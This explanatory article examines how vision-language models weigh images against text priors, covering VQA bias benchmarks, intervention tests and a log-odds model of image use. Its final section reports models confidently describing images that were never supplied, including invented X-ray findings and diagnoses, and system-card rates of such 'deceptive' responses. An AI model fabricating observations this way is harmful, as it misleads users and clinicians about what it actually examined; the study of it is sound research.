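# Zero, opportunistic and primary use of images in vision-language models

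## How a vision-language model combines an image with a question

A vision-language model is a computer program that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about medical scans. The introductory text *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) defines the term more broadly to include programs that output scores or structured predictions, but the models discussed here answer in words.

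A correct answer from a vision-language model does not show whether the model used the image, guessed from the question, or did some of both, and the mix can vary from one question to the next. The working terms zero, opportunistic and primary use, defined in the next section, mark points along that range. Following one question through a typical model helps explain why the range exists.

### From pixels to a probability

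Suppose a doctor uploads a chest X-ray and types "Is there fluid around the lung?" A common current design handles the request with a vision encoder, a projection and a language model, in that order.

The vision encoder cuts the image into small squares (patches) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the image is 896 by 896 pixels and each patch is 14 by 14, giving a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches then shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, so 256 vectors represent the whole X-ray. Each vector covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, and a thin rim of fluid at the base of one lung might occupy only a few of these squares.

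These vectors are not yet in a form that a language model can take. A language model works on tokens (words or pieces of words), and it represents each token by a vector of fixed length, its embedding. The projection converts image vectors into vectors of that same length. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, did this in their model LLaVA with a single matrix:

H = W · Z, where Z = g(X)

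Here X is the image, g the vision encoder, Z the encoder's output, W the projection matrix and H the resulting sequence of "visual tokens". Later models often replace W with a small neural network that does the same job. In Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, the projected vectors join the language model's input like the embedding of any other token (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

The language model now has one sequence of tokens, some from the X-ray and some from the question. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted mixture of information from the positions before it. The visual tokens can affect the answer through attention. The model computes new weights for each input, and nothing in its design forces the weights on the visual tokens to be large or the information they carry to change the output.

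At the end the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. It might give 0.62 to "Yes", 0.35 to "No" and the small remainder to everything else (these figures are invented). The program picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer | image, question) = P(x₁ | image, question) × P(x₂ | image, question, x₁) × …

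*CWCD* (2026), a paper on generating chest X-ray reports, describes the same arrangement, in which the input at each step consists of the visual tokens, the prompt and the part of the report already written. The text already written can influence what comes next. After the model writes "Yes", a sentence about a blurred lung margin can become likely because of the X-ray or because such sentences tend to follow "Yes" in radiology text, so visual detail in an answer is weak evidence that the detail came from the image.

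Designs vary. A survey by Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?*, counts the arrangement above as one of four families. Another includes models such as CLIP, which encode images and texts separately and only measure how well they match. Some recent models also feed image features into the language model at more than one point. Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token. It then adds visual features from several layers of the encoder at corresponding layers of the language model, as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes. This technique is called DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares three implementations, of which only the original adds extra tokens or finer resolution at the later entry points. An experimenter who wants to cut off the image inside such a model has to block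 every entry point.

### The answer that needs no image

Developers usually train the language model to predict the next token of text before anyone connects an encoder to it. In the first stage of training LLaVA, Liu and colleagues froze both the encoder and the language model and adjusted only W, using 595,000 image-caption pairs. In the second, they kept the encoder frozen and adjusted W and the language model together, using 158,000 generated examples of instructions and answers for the chatbot version. The language model could therefore already continue almost any sentence, including a question about an X-ray, before training on images first changed its weights.

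The model will answer with or without the X-ray, because the final step of its computation always produces a full set of next-token probabilities that add up to one. It has no special state for "no evidence received". A model can learn to write "I cannot see an image", but that is just another possible string of tokens, alongside "Yes" and "No".

The text prior is the answer a model would give, and the probability it would assign to that answer, from the question and its stored knowledge alone. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) attribute what they call textual priors to the phrasing of the question and the knowledge the model memorised in training. In the example, the question could favour "yes" if doctors mostly ask about fluid when they suspect it, while memorised knowledge could favour "no" if written reports mostly mention fluid to rule it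 out. Finding out which effect is stronger in a given model requires testing it.

Having a prior is no fault. A radiologist has one too, and a careful reasoner combines it with the evidence by Bayes' rule:

odds of "yes" after the image = odds of "yes" before × likelihood ratio of the image

Suppose the prior probability of fluid is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If an X-ray like this one is twenty times as probable when fluid is present as when it is absent, the odds become 5 to 1, or about 83%. A model whose output stays at 20% has in effect treated the X-ray as uninformative, with a likelihood ratio of 1. Neural networks don't necessarily do this calculation, but their outputs can be judged against it. Accuracy alone can mislead, because where most patients have no fluid, the model stuck at 20% answers "no" every time and is usually right.

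### Grounding, in this sense and others

Researchers often call an answer "grounded" if it depends on the image. From here on, visual grounding means that an answer depends on the image content relevant to the question. The word "grounding" has at least three other uses.

In computer vision, visual grounding often means locating the object that a phrase refers to, usually by drawing a box around it. Philosophers and cognitive scientists use "the symbol grounding problem" for the question of how words come to refer to things in the world when a system handles them only as symbols. Developers of text-based assistants call an answer grounded when a supplied document supports it.

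These senses differ from the one used here, which concerns whether an answer changes when the X-ray does. A model could draw a correct box around the base of the lung and still answer the question about fluid from its text prior. It could also answer "yes" because the referral letter mentions fluid, in which case the letter would support the answer even though the model hadn't used the X-ray. The symbol grounding problem concerns meaning in general, and we don't need to solve it to test whether an answer depends on the X-ray.

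The literature uses the term "visual grounding" loosely. *Taking a HINT*, a paper on making models rely on the image regions that people find relevant, describes poor visual grounding as failing to link words to those regions and relying instead on superficial correlations in language. Its example is a model that answers "yellow" to a question about the colour of bananas regardless of the picture. This description does not separate whether a model can locate objects in an image from whether its answers depend on the image.

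### What the early datasets showed

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) introduced visual question answering as a task with free-form questions, and collected about 614,000 questions on about 205,000 photographs. They knew that models might guess the answers, so they told the question writers to ask only things that required the image. They then trained a network that received only the question. It scored 50.39%, compared with 57.75% for the best network that received both the question and the image. A network that received only the image scored 28.13%, slightly less than the 29.66% for answering "yes" to every question.

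People scored 40.81% without seeing the image and 83.30% with it. The network without the image seems to have done considerably better than people without it, though the comparison is rough because the human scores come from a different portion of the test data. The network probably did better because it had trained on the answers to hundreds of thousands of similar questions, and had learned patterns specific to this dataset on top of common sense. The image also helped the network very unevenly. It raised accuracy on "what color" questions from 33.37% to 43.53%, but on "how many" questions the network with the image did worse than the one without (40.33% against 43.78%).

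*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Always answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a", without looking at the image, was right 87% of the time, because the question writers could see the image and seldom asked about things that were not in it. Balancing P(A), the distribution of answers across the whole dataset, would not have helped, because a network can still link particular words in the question to particular answers. The answers need to be spread out in P(A|Q), their distribution given the question.

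To address this, they paired the images. For each image, question and answer, a crowd worker looked through 24 similar images for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. A network that ignores the image gives the same answer to both and must get at least one wrong. The strongest network in their comparison, trained on the original data, scored 60.36% on the original test and 54.22% on the balanced one. Training on the full balanced dataset raised its score on the balanced test to 59.14%.

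The pairs also showed more directly than any average score how much a network used the image. After training on the original data, one network that could weight parts of the image gave the same answer for both images in 59.9% of pairs and was right on both in only 13.5%. After training on the balanced data, the figures were 49.4% and 17.7%. The labels are imperfect, since new annotators gave the second image the same answer as the first for about 9% of the questions. A network that ignored the image would have given the same answer in every pair, so this one made partial use of the image even after training on the original data.

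Balancing did not end the problem. One reason was that workers could find no suitable second image for 22% of the questions, typically because the object was too small or the alternative was rare, such as a banana that is not yellow. The procedure therefore tended to fail where the text prior was strongest. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) gave another reason in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. Training and test questions still had similar answer distributions, so any biases that models learned from the training data still helped them on the test.

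VQA-CP, for "changing priors", therefore contains the same questions, re-sorted so that each type of question has different common answers in training and in testing. In one version, "tennis" was the most common sport in training and "skiing" in the test. Every existing model tested on VQA-CP scored much lower. The winner of the 2016 competition on the original task fell from 59.71% on the balanced dataset to 36.33% on its re-sorted version. On yes/no questions it fell from 77.91% to 41.01%, which is worse than tossing a coin, so what it had learned about likely answers now lowered its score. On questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor numbers, it fell much less, from 51.76% to 40.57%.

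VQA-CP became a standard benchmark, but researchers soon learned to score well on it without solving the problem it was meant to test. Teney and colleagues pointed out in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) that its training and test answer distributions were roughly inverses of each other. If the usual training answer to a type of question was "no", a method could gain by answering mostly "yes". Nearly all published methods also used the test set to choose between versions of a model. Teney and colleagues built baselines of no practical use, and one that picked answers at random beat the best published methods on some question types. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) still found methods with the same defects.

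The networks of 2016 learned most of their guesses from the question-answering dataset, so changing the dataset could change the guesses. Current models are harder to correct this way because their text prior comes from a vast body of other text. Rearranging the test questions does not remove what they have already learned about bananas or about fluid around the lung.

### Changing one input and watching the output

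The score of a question-only network gives a lower limit on how well guessing can do on a dataset. It does not measure how another network, trained with images, uses them. Sim and colleagues make a related objection to comparing text-only with multimodal models. The two may differ in size as well as in their inputs, and the extra trainable parameters can raise the score even if the visual features are irrelevant.

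An intervention avoids this by changing one input to a single model, holding everything else fixed and comparing the outputs. For the X-ray, the experimenter replaces or removes the picture and keeps the wording and settings the same. If P("yes") is 0.62 with the patient's X-ray and 0.61 with a blank square, the X-ray made almost no difference to that answer, whereas a fall to 0.15 would show that it mattered. Where the model's probabilities are available, comparing them is better than comparing the final words, because a shift from 0.95 to 0.55 is a large change that still leaves "yes" as the answer.

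Singla and colleagues kept the images the same and varied the question. They had a model generate four versions of a question for each of 540 images, so differences in accuracy between versions could not come from the images. The paper acknowledges that some questions could still be harder than others, so six of the eleven models also received the same questions without the image. Varying the wording shows how much accuracy depends on phrasing, and withholding the image shows how much it depends on having the image.

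Researchers can also intervene inside a model. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) used a method called attention knockout on two models that answer questions about short videos. The method leaves the prompt and video intact but blocks attention from chosen words in the prompt to the visual tokens. It does this by setting the attention scores between them to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding weights exactly zero.

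Replacing the image can give ambiguous evidence about how the model uses it. A blank square removes the lung, but it is also an unusual picture that may provoke an unusual response. Another patient's X-ray looks natural but differs in many ways besides the fluid. If the answer changes after such a swap, something in the image affected it, but that could be a label in the corner of the film. If the answer stays the same for one patient, the model may still use X-rays in general, because the two images may have called for the same answer.

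## What it means to use an image as evidence

When changing an X-ray changes a model's answer, the answer may still depend on the image only slightly, or on the wrong part of it, and the model may use the image differently for the next question. The terms zero grounding, opportunistic use and primary use distinguish these possibilities. They are working terms with no settled definition in the literature, so each must be tied to something an experimenter can observe.

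### The definitions

Zero grounding means the answer is the same whatever the image shows. For the question "Is there fluid around the lung?", a model with zero grounding gives "yes" the same probability for a clear lung and for one surrounded by fluid. Nobody can test every possible image, so a claim of zero grounding rests on a sample of images and a tolerance for small changes in the probability.

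Primary use, or full grounding, means that the answer follows the relevant image content whenever the question requires it, and that clear visual evidence overrides the text prior. An experimenter could check this by editing the X-ray. Adding fluid should change the answer from "no" to "yes", even if the wording of the question makes "no" more likely, and changing the lettering in the corner of the film should not affect the answer.

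Partial grounding covers everything between zero and primary use of the image. Opportunistic use is one pattern within it, in which the model uses the image when the text prior is weak or the visual cue is easy, rather than whenever the question requires it. "Opportunistic" doesn't imply that the model plans this. The term describes behaviour across many questions, so a single answer can show zero grounding but not opportunistic use.

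These definitions depend on what counts as relevant content. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (Jojic, Li and Zhou, 2026) defines "model-causal visual evidence" as the image regions that, when altered, change a model's distribution of answers. This suits the paper's purpose of labeling regions with little effort by pooling the responses of several models. It would not work for defining primary use, because anything that affected a model's answers, including the lettering, would count as evidence. Relevance has to depend on the question, and for the fluid question the relevant content is the part of the film where fluid would show.

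### A weight on the image

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, and a weight w can then represent how much of the visual evidence reaches the answer:

log-odds of "yes" = text prior + w × visual evidence

The text prior enters as log-odds, the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P). The visual evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is positive if the image favours "yes" and negative if it favours "no". When the weight w is 0, the image has no effect, which is zero grounding. When w is near 1, the image has about the effect that Bayes' rule gives it, which corresponds to primary use. A weight above 1 would give the image too much influence. The equation is an illustration, and a network could behave roughly this way without computing anything like it.

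Suppose the text prior is 95% "yes" (log-odds 2.94) and the X-ray is clear enough to favour "no" by 100 to 1 (log-odds −4.61). With w = 0, the probability of "yes" stays at 95%. With w = 1, the log-odds are −1.66 and the probability falls to about 16%. With w = 0.5, the log-odds are 0.64 and the probability falls to about 65%, so "yes" is still the more likely answer. Halving the weight takes the square root of the likelihood ratio, so evidence of 100 to 1 acts like evidence of 10 to 1.

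The table shows the probability of "yes" for the same X-ray when the text prior differs.

| Text prior for "yes" | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 80% | 28.6% | 3.8% |
| 95% | 95% | 65.5% | 16.0% |
| 99% | 99% | 90.8% | 49.7% |

With w fixed at 0.5, the model's answer follows the X-ray when the prior is 80% and follows the prior when it is 95%. Someone who saw only the answers would conclude that the model had ignored the X-ray in the second case, although its weight was the same in both. At half weight, a 100-to-1 image counts as 10 to 1, so it overturns any prior weaker than that (about 91%) and loses to any stronger one. An easier visual cue can also change the answer. An image that favoured "no" by 1,000 to 1 would count as about 32 to 1, enough to overturn the 95% prior, which is odds of 19 to 1. A constant low weight therefore produces both halves of the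 opportunistic pattern without a mechanism for choosing when to use the image.

The bottom row shows why the definition of primary use mentions clear evidence. When the prior puts 99% on one answer and the image favors another by 100 to 1, even a model that gives the image its full weight ends up at about 50%. The stronger the prior, the clearer the visual evidence must be to override it.

### Measuring the weight

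Log-odds can distinguish between ways of using an image that lead to the same answers. If a model gives the X-ray a constant weight of 0.5, the X-ray shifts the log-odds by 2.30 whatever the prior. A model that used the image fully on one question and not at all on the other would show shifts of 4.61 and 0.

To estimate the shift, experimenters compare the model's output for the real image with its output for an empty one. Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, also write the log-odds as a language prior plus a visual term, and measure the prior by showing the model a plain grey square. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) applies the same subtraction to whole claims, since a claim can be probable simply because it is plausible. Two inputs that both remove the visual information can give different estimates of the prior. In *Vision-language models for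 chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models whether particular findings were present in chest X-rays. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" 30.5% of the time with no image and never with an image of random noise.

The most direct test of the equation comes from Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*. They gave four open models questions with an image and a text passage that supported different answers, such as a photograph of a blue sky and a passage describing a grey one. They blurred the image in steps, replaced a growing share of the passage's words with random ones, and measured the log-odds between the two answers. Their equation has a second weighted term for the passage:

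log-odds = prior + β_T × text evidence + β_V × visual evidence

To get the evidence terms, they measured each model's log-odds with the passage alone and with the image alone, then subtracted its log-odds for the bare question. They fitted the two weights on conditions with at most one source degraded, then predicted the answers to new questions with both degraded. The predictions explained 80% to 86% of the variance for three of the models and 69% for Gemma3.

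For these models, blending the two sources with fairly stable weights describes the behaviour better than switching to whichever source makes the model more confident. Switching could also produce a smooth average shift as one source got worse, but when Barua and colleagues tested it, it explained 22 to 35 percentage points less of the variance than blending. The fitted blending weights also carried over, almost without loss, to tests in which the experimenters blacked out parts of the image and made the passage less relevant.

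This is good evidence against one kind of switch. But a model could still use images on some types of question and not on others, and the fitted weights did differ somewhat between datasets. The experiment also set images against passages without varying the prior separately, as the comparison in the table above would require. For Qwen3.5, the prior counted only 0.53 to 0.66 times as much as it should under Bayes' rule.

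β_V and w also differ in what they count as visual evidence. Barua and colleagues measure visual evidence by how the model responds to the image. A model that could not detect fluid would register no visual evidence, and β_V would not reveal the problem. The w in the X-ray example compares the model's response with what the image supports, so estimating it requires an outside standard, such as a radiologist's reading. A w of 0.5 could mean that the model extracted half of the evidence and used all of what it extracted, or extracted all of the evidence and used half.

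Giving the image a high weight doesn't make the answer right, either. Zhang and colleagues asked three models about attributes such as colour and material ("Is the jacket leather?") and collected 10,791 answers to questions where the correct answer was "no". The prior measured on the grey square correlated only weakly with wrong answers (0.07 to 0.18). The log-odds measured with the real image correlated strongly (0.76 to 0.84), but this is almost inevitable because a model says "yes" when its log-odds are positive. The errors on materials such as rubber, paper and leather are more informative, because the models said "yes" although the prior did not favour it. The images had pushed the models towards the wrong answer, so giving the images more weight would have made the errors worse.

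### Three routes to opportunistic use

The simplest explanation is that a model always gives the image a low weight. If so, it should do worse where the linguistic prior is strong, even if it can see what it needs to. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) reports this pattern in all five models it covers. Accuracy on the final task was lower under very strong linguistic priors, even on items where the model had correctly answered separate questions about the visual evidence. A model that stopped using the image whenever the prior was strong would produce the same result, so the finding is consistent with both explanations.

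The second route is for the model to use the image in some cases and ignore it in others. Suppose that, at a prior of 95%, a model gave the clear X-ray full weight in half of all cases and no weight in the rest. Its probability of "yes" would be 16% in the first group and 95% in the second, for an average of about 56%, whereas a constant weight of 0.5 would give about 65% every time. The spread of the individual probabilities distinguishes these patterns better than the average does.

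Image use appears to vary by case, but the cause is unclear. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of the image relevant to the question and found that next-token probabilities barely changed on 40% to 97% of samples, across six models and three benchmarks. When blurring a sample had little effect on one model, it tended to have little effect on the others too (an average rank correlation of 0.40). This suggests that image use depends partly on the question or the image, not just on the model's design. The cause could be a strong prior that the models share, a detail that is hard to see, or a question that can be answered without the blurred region.

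The third route is reliance on coarse scene cues in place of the queried detail. A model might register that an X-ray shows an elderly patient with several tubes, and raise the probability of fluid without extracting anything from the base of the lung. The equation can represent this if it has separate terms for the scene and the detail:

log-odds = text prior + w_scene × scene evidence + w_detail × detail evidence

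(Simply adding the terms assumes that scene and detail are independent given the answer, which is rarely exactly true.) With w_scene at 1 and w_detail at 0, the image affects every answer. The model does well when the scene is enough to infer the answer and fails when the detail differs from what one would expect in that scene.

*Ill-Posed by Design* (Meivar, Perek and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this kind of reliance. The researchers asked 12 open models for the real size of objects in photographs, such as the height of a microwave in centimetres. A single photograph does not determine an object's size, so a model has to combine imperfect cues. Eight of the 12 models were less accurate when shown only a different object from the same photograph than when shown only the right one. Warping the perspective of the scene made little difference. Most of these models apparently used the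 image to identify the object, then relied largely on stored knowledge of how big such objects usually are.

*Evidence-RL* (2026) tests for reliance on the wrong content by hiding the region thought to contain the evidence and measuring how far the log-likelihood of the model's answer falls. It then hides other regions of the same size and compares the falls. If they are similar, the answer depends on the image but not specifically on the supposed evidence region. The test requires choosing the right region, and the paper takes its regions from ready-made boxes around objects, which may not contain the evidence needed to answer a given question.

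### Having evidence and basing an answer on it

Epistemologists draw a similar distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines basing as the relation between a belief and a reason for which the person holds it. A juror may remember a sound alibi, which is a good reason to think the defendant innocent, but think so only because he has a kind face. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, calls a belief merely justifiable when the believer has sufficient reasons but has not connected them to the belief. Bondy and Carter, in *Well-Founded Belief*, call a belief well-founded when it is based on good reasons.

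We can borrow the distinction without deciding whether a vision-language model has beliefs. A model "has" the evidence if the information is present somewhere in the network, and "bases" its answer on that evidence if the information helps determine the answer in the right way. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses the term visual ignorance for cases where a model can represent the relevant evidence without using it to determine the answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that later layers often direct attention to the right region even when the answer is wrong. Attention to a region shows where information could have come from, but it is weaker evidence that the network extracted the answer from that region, so in some of these cases the model may not have the evidence at all.

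Philosophers disagree about what it means to base a belief on a reason, and their accounts correspond to different tests. On causal accounts, the reason must cause the belief. Bondy's *Epistemic basing relation* (2017) summarises the dispositional account, on which a person bases a belief on a reason if she is disposed to revise or give up the belief when she loses the reason. Evans's *The problem of the basing relation* starts from the observation that whether a belief is kept or lost depends on whether its basis is. Removing an image and checking whether the answer changes is nearly a test of this disposition.

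On doxastic accounts, whether a belief is based on a reason depends on whether the reason seems good to the believer. The closest equivalent for a model would be its own explanation, such as "the blurred margin indicates fluid". But a model can produce such a sentence from patterns in radiology text, so the explanation may not show where the answer came from.

Causation alone is too weak a requirement. In Alvin Plantinga's standard counterexample, a man is so rattled by seeing Sylvia that he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia caused the belief but is no evidence for it. *Epistemic Reasons II* makes the same point with a brain lesion that causes groundless beliefs. The lesion explains why the person has the beliefs, but it is not her reason for them. In response, Kevin McCain requires a direct cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy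 describes his view. John Turri requires that the causation manifest one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of taking experience at face value.

Turri's condition is the more useful one for models. Every effect of an image on an answer passes through many layers, so it is unclear what "direct" would mean. But a cognitive trait has a natural equivalent in a regular tendency to answer "yes" when there is fluid and "no" when there isn't. That tendency shows up only across many images, so changing one picture and seeing one answer change cannot establish that the model based its answer on the evidence.

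### Hard cases

Suppose first that the prior and the image agree. With a text prior of 95% and an X-ray that favours "yes" by 100 to 1, a model at w = 1 gives "yes" a probability of 99.95%. Removing the X-ray lowers this to 95%, so the answer is still "yes". The encyclopedia illustrates such overdetermination with a table that has four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, where either the four or the fifth alone would hold it up. Meivar and colleagues point out the same problem within the image, where hiding one of several redundant cues may change nothing even if the model uses it. A model can therefore make primary use of an image and still give the same answer when the image is removed. Substituting a clear X-ray with no fluid would distinguish primary use from zero grounding, because a model at w = 1 would then answer "no" and a model with zero grounding would still answer "yes".

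Even under primary use, a strong prior can outweigh a blurred image. If the X-ray is so blurred that it favours "no" by only 2 to 1, a model at w = 1 with a 95% prior still correctly says "yes", with a probability of about 90%. There is no need to lower w, because the blur has already reduced the visual evidence. According to studies reviewed in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), human perception works in a similar way, with people weighting each sense by its current reliability, not by how well they could have predicted the answer without it. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that suppressing the language prior when an image is ambiguous can remove a useful inference.

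Blur tests are harder to interpret for this reason. As Zhou and colleagues point out, an unchanged answer can still be justified if enough evidence survives the blurring. Some evidence suggests that models discount damaged images too little. In *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), corrupted visual input reduced 14 models' accuracy by an average of 1.9 percentage points more than having no visual input did. A model that discounted damaged evidence correctly would, on average, do no worse with it than without it. But the effect is small, and some kinds of corruption may actively mislead models.

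A sharp image can also lack the information needed to answer a question. In *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, Kim, Song and Lim (2026) hid the relevant region of the image from InstructBLIP, an older model. Its confidence in its original answer fell by 0.143, compared with 0.026 when they hid a random region of the same size, so the model did depend on the right region. But the size of the fall predicted no better than chance whether a question could be answered from the image. The other signals they tried, including the model's confidence, did little better, so this model may have carried little usable information about answerability. In any case, a model can depend heavily on an image that doesn't settle the question, such as an inconclusive X-ray, and its answer should then ideally be uncertain.

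Some questions don't need the image at all, such as "How many lungs do people usually have?" under an X-ray. The same answer for every image is then correct, which is why the definition of primary use applies only where the question needs the image. Deciding which questions those are is harder than it sounds, because it depends on what the answerer already knows. Developers often estimate it from the accuracy that remains when they remove the images, but guessing inflates that figure. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the chance score c from both accuracies:

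share kept without the image = (accuracy without image − c) / (accuracy with image − c)

Before the correction, one small model kept 83% of its accuracy on the BLINK benchmark and 85% on MathVerse. After the correction, it kept 27% and 66%. Each corrected figure still describes only one model on one set of questions. If a test set asks about fluid only on X-rays with fluid, a model can score 100% by always saying "yes", even though every question requires the X-ray.

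A model's answers can also change with the image without following its content. One model in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues behaves roughly this way. Meivar and colleagues found a milder version when they enlarged or shrank the object in the picture and the size estimates changed in no consistent direction. These answers resemble the belief about the scalded leg, in that the image causes them without supporting them. Because the answers vary with the image, the definitions class them as partial grounding rather than zero grounding. They are not opportunistic use either, because the image never helps, and the sign of its term in the equation is unrelated to the truth.

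The last case is an image that only reveals which dataset the question came from. Lotfinia and colleagues note that earlier medical image classifiers learned to exploit signs of how an image was acquired when those signs correlated with disease prevalence. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of a set of chest X-rays come from portable bedside machines, and that fluid is present in 60% of those and 20% of the rest. A model that answers "yes" for every portable film and "no" for every other one scores 70% without using anything visible in the lungs. Always answering "no" would score 60%.

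The type of X-ray machine used to take a film counts as evidence under Bayes' rule, but it is not the content the question is about. A model that relies on it is partially grounded through a coarse cue, and its accuracy would fall sharply at a hospital that used portable machines for routine screening. Swapping in a film from the same type of machine with the opposite finding would expose this reliance, because the model's answer would stay the same.

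### One scale or several

The weight w suggests a single scale from zero grounding to primary use. A single scale is enough at the zero end, where the model never uses the image and none of the image's content affects the output. But further along the scale, at least four quantities can vary separately.

How often the image counts is the share of questions on which the answer would change if the relevant content of the image did. This measure is the easiest to report and to misread. With 100-to-1 images, the model with w fixed at 0.5 would score 100% if every prior put 80% on the wrong answer, and 0% if every prior put 95% on it. The figure therefore depends on the questions as much as on the model, and it means little without a measure of how strong the priors were.

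The image's weight in an answer is closer to a property of the model, but experimenters can only estimate it from probabilities, which many commercial systems do not fully disclose. The estimate also doesn't show which content in the image influenced the answer. In the experiments of Meivar and colleagues, six of the twelve models did better with the object's own pixels than with a random patch of the same size. Five gained from a thin ring of the object's surroundings, and these were models that made weaker use of the object's pixels. Specificity therefore has to be measured separately, as *Evidence-RL* does by comparing hidden regions.

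Detecting that an image is missing seems to be a separate ability from using an image as evidence. In the chest X-ray audit, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B each changed about half of their correct answers when the experimenters swapped in an X-ray with the opposite finding. With no image, Gemma declined to answer every question about whether a finding was present, while Qwen went on answering. In principle, a model with zero grounding could still detect every missing image, by registering whether visual tokens had arrived without using their content.

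## Answering when no image is supplied

A vision-language model that answers without an image may also describe what the missing image shows. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call a confident description of this kind a mirage, and distinguish it from the more familiar kind of hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a real input, such as a dog to a photograph of an empty street. In a mirage, there is no image. The answer can still be correct, because the model sometimes guesses right, for example about a missing X-ray.

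### Two hundred questions with no pictures

To measure how often mirages occur, Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories. The questions cover subjects such as fractures, licence plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. The researchers sent each one without an image or any hint that one was missing. Where a question could make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added an instruction to answer from the image. GPT-5 graded every response, checking whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

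Every model tested had an average rate above 60%, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The tests also included GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw*. Newer versions of a model sometimes had higher rates than older ones.

The models invented specific details. Asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a report with the usual headings and the line "No pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lung). Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke on a brain scan, read a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked the same question about a tissue sample, GPT-5 identified it as kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as heart muscle.

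The grading is crude because it would count a refusal as a mirage if the refusal mentioned neither the image nor any doubt, but would not count a detailed invention that contained one hedge. The grader was also one of the models tested. These problems make the exact rates uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain rates above 60% in every model.

The rates also depend on the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", the rates for most models rose to between 90% and 100%. Evaluators often use such instructions because they improve accuracy when there is an image. The models detected missing images more often in their ordinary chat interfaces than through the API, which other software uses to call them. But adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question largely removed that advantage. The added line was false, and a model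 that checked for visual tokens would have found none.

### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a non-existent medical image and give a final diagnosis, 200 times for each of five image types: chest X-ray, brain MRI, electrocardiogram, pathology slide and skin mole. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common outcomes, but diseases together outnumbered them and included melanoma, carcinoma and a severe type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

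Since there was no image, the distribution of answers over 200 runs estimates the model's text prior for that wording. The wording may explain much of the skew. The prompt stated that there was one attachment, called it "my" scan and asked for a "final diagnosis", and people who write that way are probably ill more often than people who attend routine screening. The experiment used one model and one template, so it does not show that mirages favour disease regardless of the question. Given a more neutral request, GPT-5 invented a normal chest X-ray. For a patient with fluid around the lung, that report could be as harmful as a false alarm.

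### How much training changes the rate

Developers can train a model to point out that an image is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training tasks in which the company removed important content from users' requests, such as the image that a question was about, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. OpenAI then tested the model on CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, with all the charts removed. The "thinking" version of GPT-5 gave what OpenAI classified as a deceptive response 9% of the time, compared with 87% for an earlier model, o3. ("Deceptive" here describes the response and implies nothing about intent.)

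Later versions did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months afterwards, gives the following rates for the same kind of test:

| Output requirements | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts with instructions such as "Only output an integer", which don't allow the model to say that the chart is missing. GPT-5.2 apparently prioritized such instructions over declining. This can't explain the whole increase, because GPT-5.2 was still about 20 points worse than GPT-5.1 under lenient requirements.

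GPT-5 scored 9% on the CharXiv test but more than 60% on Phantom-0 (lower is better). The tests differ in their questions and grading, and perhaps in the model settings used. The CharXiv test also closely resembles tasks OpenAI used in training, so the good result may not have carried over to other kinds of question.

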